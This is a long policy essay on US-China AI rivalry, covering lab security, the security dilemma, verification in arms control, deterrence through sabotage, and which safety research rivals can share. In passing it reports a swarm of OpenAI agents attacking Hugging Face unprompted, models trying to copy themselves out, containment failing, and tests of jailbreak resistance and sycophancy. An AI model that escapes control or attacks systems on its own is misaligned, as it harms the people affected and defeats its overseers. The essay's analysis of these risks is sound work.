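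Defenders also argue that fear of China will pay for security. The strongest protections need government help, and Sacks's remark suggests how to get it. Some people who worry about AI have turned to the national security establishment for this reason, seeing too much political opposition to anything else. But the money hasn't clearly gone to guarding labs. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies such as Palantir and Scale AI won large military contracts. The companies in Transformer's account asked for contracts, data centres and lighter regulation, but none asked for stricter lab security.

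A more ambitious reply is that someone can both warn about China and urge restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to do both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had called slowing down impossible, because autocracies would carry on even if democracies did not. Two developments that had little to do with China changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to.

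Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier lab with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, paying attention to how to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he would let the democracies slow down only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan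 a Cold War script*, Stan, 2026).

From the American side, warning about China is compatible with restraint in AI development, because chip controls that lengthen the US lead leave more time for caution. To Beijing, the same plan looks like an invitation to slow down while a rival keeps the chips and stays ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

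The plan also puts the lead over China first when the two concerns conflict. Amodei treats uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone, but the need to keep that lead limits how much anyone may do about it. The limit could still leave plenty of room to act. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is about nine times China's computing power, so it might lose little by slowing down. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears powerful AI will escape human control, yet assumes that the same AI will obediently serve the Chinese state.

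Beijing reacted within two days. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), although Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed it as a plan for safety. The foreign ministry called the warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In another Global Times article, reprinted as Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in Amodei wanting both China's cooperation and a wider American lead over it. Global Times cared about the wording too, counting the essay's 12 mentions of China, but Xiang's complaint was about the policy.

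Talks continued despite the reaction. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, then announced that an AI dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said that such a system requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) welcomed the hotline and again called for coordination with China alongside export controls. So one can warn about China and still get modest cooperation. An agreement to slow down together would require much more of Beijing, and it has not yet been tested whether one is possible alongside such warnings.

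### One lock, two reasons

Suppose a lab installs one of RAND's hardware limits on outgoing data. Its managers could tell staff and the public that the hardware is there to stop any capable thief, or to stop China. The hardware works equally well either way, but the reason they give is likely to affect other decisions.

Naming China as the main threat can affect whom a lab keeps out. Managers worried about any thief would limit access by job and monitor everyone, while those worried about China would be tempted to screen people by nationality or family ties. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 excluded foreigners of every nationality, including those from allied countries. A rule like that can cause a lab to lose some of its safety researchers, and it does nothing to stop an American thief or a model that tries to copy itself out.

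Naming China as the main threat also affects whether officials would help Chinese labs protect their own models. Officials worried about theft by anyone would have reason to help, but those worried about China would see it as strengthening an adversary. Warnings about China also lend support to chip controls, sanctions and the case against regulation, while warnings about theft in general support little beyond better security.

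Neutral wording has limits. Chinese officials can guess which countries an American lab has in mind when it prepares for "the most capable states". The lab's security staff also need to know which groups are attacking and how, so intelligence agencies will have to name China when they brief them, even if the public standard doesn't.

General rules can also become specific over time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to the idea that governments could control AI by restricting hardware, and says China became the main target only gradually. Lab security rules could narrow in the same way. If managers talk about "any capable thief" but investigate only their Chinese colleagues, staff will conclude that the rules are aimed at China.

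## The security dilemma applied to secrets and locks

Chinese officials, much like a lab's own staff, have to judge American security measures by what they can see of them. A measure that Americans mean purely as protection may alarm Beijing, and Beijing's response may then alarm Washington. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

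The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought the dilemma arose wherever groups lived side by side with no authority above them. Even if nobody wants a war, each group may fear attack and gather power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group a new reason to be afraid.

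In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai described a similar cycle in AI. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai thinks that the harder China and the United States each seek security through technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create, unless they agree on shared guardrails. Cai was describing attempts to get ahead, and protecting what a country already has may work differently.

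*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) contrasts home security with national defense. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but the means a state uses to protect itself often threaten other states. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping safe, yet the same navy could raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever British ministers intended. Lab security should do little harm to cooperation if, like window bars, it threatens only thieves. If it also threatens other states, as the navy did, friendly explanations won't help much.

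### Reassure or stand firm

The spiral model is Jervis's account of how frightened states drift into conflict. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) summarises how states that seek only security can still compete and strain their relations. Each takes the other's precautions as a sign of hostility and responds with more of its own. The remedy is for a state to reassure the other by holding back where it safely can and showing that it understands the other's fears.

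In a 1976 book, Jervis compared this with the deterrence model, in which the other state really wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions then invite further demands, so the remedy is to stand firm. The two models give opposite advice, and a government has to choose between them without being sure of the other side's aims.

Governments have made both mistakes. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Anyone who reasoned like this would have treated a Soviet objection as proof of guilt, when the Soviets might have just been afraid. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They remembered the First World War as an avoidable accident, took Hitler for a man with limited grievances, and tried to satisfy him.

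Americans who name China as the main threat to the labs usually follow the deterrence model, at least implicitly. They assume that weak security invites theft and see no reason to apologise for protecting the labs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could push China into one follows the spiral model. Each model may fit a different part of China. Companies that copy American models because it is cheap will probably do less of it if it becomes harder, whether or not anyone reassures them. The government's decision whether to launch a crash programme could depend much more on what it fears the Americans are doing. If so, American policy should combine strong security with reassurance about American aims, and measures that protect the labs without frightening Beijing are especially valuable because they make sense under either model.

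### Which measures threaten a rival

Jervis thought that two variables largely determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether defence has the advantage, meaning that holding territory is easier than taking it. When it does, a state can become much safer while making others only slightly less safe. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. When they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, and the weapons an aggressor buys reveal its intentions.

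Jervis suggests judging whether attack or defence has the advantage by asking whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. Nobody has published such a figure for AI labs, but it surely varies with the attacker. A lab can probably keep out criminals and ordinary industrial spies at a bearable cost, but RAND's findings suggest that the most capable states have the advantage.

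Jervis observes that states that are easy to hurt react to the first ambiguous sign of danger, while states with a margin of safety can wait for better evidence. An American government that thinks it could lose its lead overnight will treat every Chinese visitor as a risk, which makes cooperation harder. Better locks would let it be less suspicious.

A lock on model weights is fairly easy to recognise as defensive. Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that keeps others out but can't enter their territory, and gives fortifications as the clearest case. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave an American data centre fits this definition well, because it can't be used to break into a lab in Hangzhou and deprives a Chinese company only of the chance to steal.

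Still, a fort can shelter an army that is preparing to attack. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in, the countries of central Europe would start to rethink their foreign policies. Similarly, a lab with excellent locks could be training a model for offensive cyberattacks. Beijing would want to know what the locks were protecting, even though the locks themselves would be harmless.

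Secrecy about progress is more troubling, because a rival can't easily tell what kind of secrecy it is. A lab may hide a training method only to stop competitors from copying it. But if it also hides how capable its newest model is, or how much of its research is now done by AI, Chinese planners can't distinguish a modest improvement from the start of an intelligence explosion, and a cautious planner will prepare for the explosion. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed weapons.

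Labs can at least partly separate these two kinds of secret. They could guard their methods closely and still publish what their models can do, what tests they have run and roughly how much computing power they used. Competitors could still infer from a surprising result that some method for achieving it exists, but publishing this information would remove much of the reason to assume the worst.

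Chip controls are a different case because they aim to slow China down, and their purpose is clear to Beijing. However their supporters would use the extra time, the controls make Americans safer by leaving China with less of something it wants for its own security and prosperity. Jervis thought the security dilemma almost insoluble when leaders believe their security requires making others insecure.

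A state will sometimes accept being weaker in return for security. In 1922 Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the Pacific. The Japanese fleet was too small to threaten America, and the American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan without protected bases. By 1930 Japanese negotiators objected to the same ratio for heavy cruisers because they thought it left the Americans able to attack. The bargain lasted for a while because both sides gained security from it. Washington's unilateral chip controls give Beijing nothing comparable, which supports Salib's doubt that China would agree to stay second.

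### How much trust sharing requires

Jervis illustrates the problem of trust with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, though any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. They would all rather eat stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a rabbit, since staying would mean eating nothing. Jervis adds that if one hunter voices suspicion of another, the rest are more likely to expect that hunter to leave, and so to leave themselves. Accusing China of theft could weaken safety cooperation in the same way, even if the accusation is true.

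Two states each decide whether to share or withhold their AI safety work, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Its choice | The other state shares | The other state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both share, because they learn more together about keeping models under control. A state that withholds while the other shares gets 3, because it receives the other's research but loses the benefits of working together. If both withhold, each gets 2 from its own work. A state that shares alone gets 0, because it receives no research in return and the contact may have helped the other side reach its secrets.

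Let *p* be the probability that the other state shares. Sharing is then worth 4*p* on average, and withholding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, so a state should share only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to share.

Now suppose the state improves its lab security so that visiting researchers can't reach the model weights. If the other side cheats, it gets only the safety work. Sharing alone is still a bad outcome, but a much less harmful one, so its value rises from 0 to 1.5. Sharing is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*. It is at least as good as withholding when 1.5 + 2.5*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so the threshold for *p* falls to 1/3.

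The example shows how a campaign to secure the labs against China could both help and hinder cooperation. Suppose a state is 70 per cent confident that the other will share, which is just enough for it to share without good locks. Public accusations then reduce its confidence to 50 per cent, so it should now share only if it has good locks. If the accusations reduced its confidence to 30 per cent, it should withhold even with good locks. The best combination is strong security with no more hostility than the facts require.

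Chip controls can change the value Beijing places on mutual sharing. If Beijing thinks that cooperation would leave it behind, mutual sharing might be worth only 3.5 to it. It would then need to be 80 per cent confident that the Americans would share if there were no good locks, or 50 per cent if there were. If the value fell below 3, Beijing would do better to withhold, however much it trusted the Americans. That situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round neither better locks nor friendlier language would solve it.

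Cooperation also depends on Beijing's threshold. Locks on American labs protect the Americans, so Washington might be willing to share at one-third while Beijing still needed two-thirds. American locks might help Beijing a little, since a partner that needs less trust is more likely to share, but locks on Chinese labs would help more. Around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles from a first strike, because a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to panic. A similar argument applies to helping Chinese labs secure their models.

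Locks also don't protect what the lab chooses to share. If a safety paper explains how to train a better model, readers can learn the method without stealing anything, and the value of sharing alone stays near 0. Very strict security could also reduce the value of sharing together by keeping the best researchers out of the meetings.

Real states can make a series of smaller choices instead of staking everything on one. Jervis recommends splitting a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. The two governments could begin by comparing how they test models for one danger, and go on to something more sensitive only if both had contributed. A state that can tolerate a small loss can also share first and see whether the other reciprocates, rather than having to predict it.

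### Open enough to check, open enough to exploit

Each side of an agreement to slow down or stop would want to check that the other was keeping to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons by agreement, even when doing so would save both sides money, because inspectors would also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that states fear cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they wanted.

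Their model has two states. State B is tempted to arm in secret, and state A offers it concessions for not doing so. Using slightly simpler symbols than theirs, B has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the benefit the deal creates, which A can offer to B and withdraw if B cheats. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ reduces the value of future gains. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If the weapon is more valuable, A needs a better chance of catching B.

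That sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because A must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking B, or by building its own weapons, than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If openness did B no military harm, there would be no maximum. Surprisingly, the two states in the model could then always find a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

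Iraq shows how badly this can go wrong. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. To prove the programmes were over, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

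The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the case is strong evidence that a government can have a good reason for secrecy and still look guilty. An American lab that refused to let Chinese inspectors see its code would also have an obvious reason, and Beijing might draw the same conclusion Washington drew about Iraq.

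Democracies have faced the same problem. Between the world wars, France would not agree to limit armies and air forces without inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. If the French saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, they might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend them. The two countries were friends, so hostility can't fully explain Britain's resistance.

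By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the trade-off is worse when a capability is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods, or located beside other secrets. AI meets most of these conditions. The same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power grid, and an inspector checking a lab's code for violations of a training limit could memorise a valuable training method. Large data centres are an exception, because they take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

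Lab security affects both how much openness a lab can safely allow and how much a rival needs. A lab that keeps its projects in separate compartments can let an inspector into one without exposing the rest, so it can safely allow more inspection. Technical methods that reveal only whether a rule has been kept would let it allow still more. But the same precautions make it harder for a rival to learn anything from outside, so the rival has to ask for more inspections.

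### When spying makes restraint possible

Some states have reached arms control agreements without inspectors because their spies could check compliance. Between the wars, the great powers failed to limit their armies but did limit large warships, in treaties signed at Washington and London. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Coe and Vaynman argue that these treaties worked because espionage was good enough to detect violations.

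Satellites later did something similar for nuclear missiles in fixed silos. Talks on freezing the arsenals failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to improvements in satellite surveillance. Each superpower could check on the other from space without letting anyone into its bases. This spying made it easier for the two sides to restrain themselves.

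Spying could have the same effect in AI. If American intelligence looked hard for a secret Chinese state project to build AGI and found nothing, Washington would have less reason to hurry. But this works only when the truth is reassuring. Chinese agents who looked closely at the leading American labs might well report that the labs were moving faster than Beijing had feared.

Spies can also watch without taking anything. A satellite photograph may show the size of a data centre and perhaps something about its power supply, but not the weights of a model. A lab can tolerate that, but not an employee who secretly reports on its progress, because the employee is likely to learn how the lab achieved it. A government that wanted to reassure its rival could leave the scale of its computing visible while protecting everything that would help the rival copy the technology.

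The most ambitious plan for using visibility comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by missile strike, rather than let that rival build an AI that allowed it to dominate the world. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage can restrain a government only if its rival can see a dangerous project in time and can tell it from an ordinary one.

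AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that either is likely. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them, though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. A sudden advance might also leave too little time to react, and a state would have to watch many labs at once.

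These weaknesses could lead to two opposite errors. American agencies might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a push towards superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead. A government that fears the second error more will be tempted to strike on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, will be tempted to strike first. Jervis described the same pressure in 1914, when military commanders believed that whoever moved first would win.

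AI Frontiers also points out that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to get ahead of it. The agents who can report on a lab's progress may be best placed to copy its methods. Even if Beijing only wanted reassurance, an American lab that caught a Chinese agent would have no way of knowing that.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage if they saw a rival turning its lead in AI into permanent dominance, since no superpower would stay passive. This prediction is reasonable, but it makes it more important for states to understand each other's projects accurately, because misjudging a project they are already prepared to threaten could be disastrous.

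The plan could make strong lab security threatening to rivals. Jervis noted that nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. When peace depends on each side being able to destroy the other's cities, a system that protects cities becomes threatening, because its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. This was one reason for the treaty limiting missile defences. If peace between AI powers came to depend on the threat of sabotage, a lab that nobody could break into would be threatening in the same way, and a rival might feel pressure to act before the lab's defences were finished.

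The security dilemma applies more to some defences than to others. A limit on outgoing data stops a thief from copying the weights but does little to stop someone who wants to wreck the computers. A facility with no outside network connection makes both theft and sabotage much harder. Beijing would have less cause to fear the data limit, because it protects American models from theft but leaves China with whatever means of sabotage it already has.

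## Which safety knowledge can be shared without giving away secrets

Security measures can't protect what a lab chooses to share, so someone has to judge what else each piece of safety knowledge would give away. Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic way to do this.

### Four risks and four areas

Their framework starts from four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on AI safety:

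- The work may advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. A government that wanted to be the only one to benefit would count this as a loss.
- It may help the rival in particular, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and equipment that come with them.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a power grid, for example, need to know where the grid is weak.
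- It may give a hostile partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of technical work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
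| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a list of what a developer should check before releasing a model. They get the lowest risk ratings because they record what both sides already know. The remaining risk is mostly political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own products. China has required foreign companies to follow telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had pushed through, although Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse the exception.

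Verification is also a good candidate for sharing, because the two sides can agree beforehand on which claim to check. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much detail the others could see.

Building verification tools is riskier than agreeing on the claim to be verified. Designing a device that records how a chip has been used may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who comes to count chips may notice how the building is guarded. A partner could also plant a flaw in a tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

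Infrastructure means the shared computers and software that safety researchers use. Someone could also use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a model for cyberattacks, though partners who share the machines are more likely to notice this. Software for running tests is much less sensitive. For example, the British government's AI Safety Institute developed a testing toolkit called Inspect, which other countries' institutes have used in a joint exercise.

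Evaluations are harder to share because the methods used to find a model's dangerous abilities can also improve its performance in ordinary use. A test that misses a dangerous ability gives false reassurance, so evaluators look for prompts and extra training that bring it out, a practice called elicitation. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests on weapons or hacking also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard, and joint testing may give a partner privileged access to the model.

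Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid the harder two.

The paper's ranking rests on reasoning and historical examples. Nobody has counted the leaks from past joint projects in each area, and the ratings "minimal" and "moderate" aren't based on numbers. Many of the low ratings also hold only under certain conditions. Protocols rate "minimal" for exposing secrets partly because negotiators could avoid sensitive subjects. Evaluators could also avoid them by testing whether a model gives false or biased answers, as the paper recommends, yet evaluations rate "moderate". The two ratings may differ partly because the paper judges only the safe part of protocol work but all of evaluation work.

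The paper leaves the benefits of each area for later research, an omission that matters to anyone choosing a topic. Protocols are safe to discuss because they contain little that is new, but for the same reason they may not make a model much safer. A government that picked topics by risk alone could hold many low-risk meetings that do little to improve safety.

One kind of leak also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four risks. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on unofficial dialogues, worry about people accidentally revealing how capable their country's models are. If a participant keeps bringing up AI-designed bioweapons, the others may conclude that an unreleased model has become good at biology, and may act on that belief even if it is wrong. A question can also reveal something, since people tend to ask about the problems they have.

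It is uncertain whether such leaks make a race worse. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of technology races. In the earlier model, more disclosure is more dangerous, while in the later one this is true only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A government's military reasons for discretion are firmer, because a rival that knows the government's weak points can target them.

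### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that also makes models better products. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. The method can train a model to refuse requests for help with a bomb, but it also trains the model to follow instructions, which both customers and armies want.

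Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, a side effect that Bucknall and colleagues call a "capability externality". Guest and Williams point out that giving a rival such a method would reduce the risk of an accident but also help the rival build more useful military systems. These side effects can be hard to foresee. Research into how models work internally, which many people pursue to make AI safer, seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts.

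Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how closely safety and capability are connected. They took 26 chat models and gave each a single capability score based on ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. For model *i* the score is

Cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + wₙBᵢₙ

Here Bᵢⱼ is the model's result on benchmark *j*, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The weights w come from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the combination capturing the most variation between models. This one score captured 71 per cent of that variation.

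Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 per cent and opposite ones give −100. They treated anything below 40 as low. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
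|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting prompts that another model wrote to defeat its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants to hear | −66.8% |
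| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. This is the "safetywashing" in the paper's title. MT-Bench is especially relevant to RLHF because it rewards the human preferences that RLHF trains for. More capable models scored higher on it, and some of the best models without chat training beat many chat-trained models.

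The study doesn't show that sharing a safety method would make a rival's models more capable. It compares different models, so it can show that capable models tend to pass a certain test, but not how a particular method would affect a model's capability or its test results. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the two versions on both. The models in the study are also from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed since.

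The correlations are still useful for choosing what to share. If a problem goes away as models improve, Chinese developers will probably solve it without American help. Sycophancy and weak safeguards did not improve in the more capable models, so outside help with these would be more valuable. It would probably also give away less, since work on them overlaps less with making a model smarter.

A low correlation doesn't make a topic safe to discuss. Weapons knowledge has the strongest negative correlation in the table, because more capable models know more about weapons, but the material needed to test for it can itself be dangerous.

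Ren and colleagues also found that people are bad at guessing which safety tests track capability, which should reduce confidence in lists made by reasoning alone. Guest and Williams, for instance, suggest three technical subjects that they expect to reveal little: keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, discouraging models from seeking power, and detecting when a model behaves abnormally. Ren and colleagues' measurements give some support to the second, since more capable models did worse on a test of power-seeking in text-based games. They didn't measure the third, because it had no well-established benchmark that fitted their study.

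### From safest to riskiest

Given those limits, this is a rough ranking of six things that American and Chinese experts might share, starting with the safest.

1. Definitions of an AI incident. Two governments can agree on these without mentioning any real model. The work is more useful than it sounds, because the same words can mean different things in the two capitals. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, warns that "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country from foreign technology. The sensitive part comes later, when somebody has to report an actual incident.

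2. Published safety frameworks. These are documents in which developers state what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several American labs have published one, and 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in 2024. Anyone can already read the texts. The small risk comes from discussing how a lab applies them, because news that it has suddenly tightened its precautions suggests that its newest model gave it a reason.

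3. Testing methods. Experts can discuss how much access an outside tester needs, how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave, or how to tell whether a model saw the test questions in training. None of this requires anyone to hand over a model. These methods rank below the frameworks because of elicitation, and a careful participant would hold back any new trick for drawing out a model's abilities.

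4. Test questions on weapons. A question about a hard step in making a pathogen tells the reader which steps are hard, and a set of answers tells them more. The test could also guide somebody who wanted to build a model that was good at the task. Some questions are public, including those in WMDP, which stand in for more dangerous ones. Sealed tests, in which neither side sees the other's questions or model, might eventually make the rest easier to use together.

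5. Training methods that make models obedient. A rival can apply a good method to all its models at once, including military ones. It may also put the method to uses that the people who shared it would dislike. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technique that stops a model from discussing explosives could stop it from discussing a banned political subject.

6. Details of a lab's defences. These come last because they could help a thief to take everything else, weights included, and they do almost nothing to make the other side's models safer. Common standards for protecting weights can leave such details out, and could include ways for an outsider to confirm that a lab complies.

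The order of the fourth and fifth items depends on whether the greater worry is China or terrorists. China has its own weapons scientists and would learn little from an American biology question, but a better training method would help its companies compete. If the greater worry is terrorists, the questions are riskier to share, because a terrorist group has no frontier model to train.

Guest and Williams separate tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests for abilities that would help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to another server. They are more willing to share techniques for the second kind, because it's hard to see how China could turn a model that evades its own operators into a weapon against the United States. They admit that the division isn't clean. A technique for testing whether a model can act alone may also help anyone trying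 to build a better agent.

Experts disagree most about training methods. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the two governments to compare how they test for extreme risks and how they organise their red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave. Singer, who also worked on the Bucknall paper, would forbid them to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge in fields like biology. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also have them share methods for making a model do what people intend (alignment) and for keeping it inside a safe environment.

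MacCarthy and Schonander don't discuss the chance that alignment methods would also make Chinese models more useful, which is a serious gap in a proposal for government talks. Their case is stronger for containment techniques. Better containment does little to make a model smarter, and existing containment failed badly with American labs' own agents in 2026.

The subjects that experts most want to discuss aren't the safest ones. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics by their value and by the chance of progress in official talks. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats came near the top when Kimmel combined the two ratings. The sample is tiny, and Kimmel found most participants through professional contacts. But the result makes sense, because neither government wants a terrorist to have a bioweapon. The two sides could compare their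 safeguards and the kinds of misuse they have seen while keeping their test questions secret.

### Is anything both useful and safe to share?

An official who distrusts sharing safety knowledge could argue that useful safety knowledge always includes some know-how, because a working method has to fit real models, and explaining it properly means explaining something about how those models are built. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made a related argument that the more complex nuclear safety devices are, the more hands-on knowledge has to be shared with them. Guest and Williams concede part of the point, since they expect many technical safety insights to help the recipient's AI programme at least somewhat.

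"Always" is too strong, because an agreed definition of an incident contains no know-how, and a demonstration that a safeguard fails can be useful to people who never learn how the model was trained. How much sharing helps a rival also depends on what the rival already has. RLHF may once have been worth hiding, but researchers published the basic method years ago, so another explanation of it would give China nothing. The objection is strongest for new, unpublished training methods, where the benefit to safety and the benefit to the rival may be nearly the same thing.

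The opposite objection is that most safety knowledge is already public, so official exchanges would add little. Researchers on both sides read the same papers. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. If Chinese scientists can reach similar results without American help, Americans have little to teach them about testing, but discussing it also carries little risk.

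This is a good reason to be relaxed about the first three items on the list, but published work leaves out a lot. A paper may describe a test but omit how often it fails in practice, and labs seldom describe problems in models they haven't released. Guest and Williams think talks would be more productive if participants could mention such things, but mentioning them also raises the risk of a leak.

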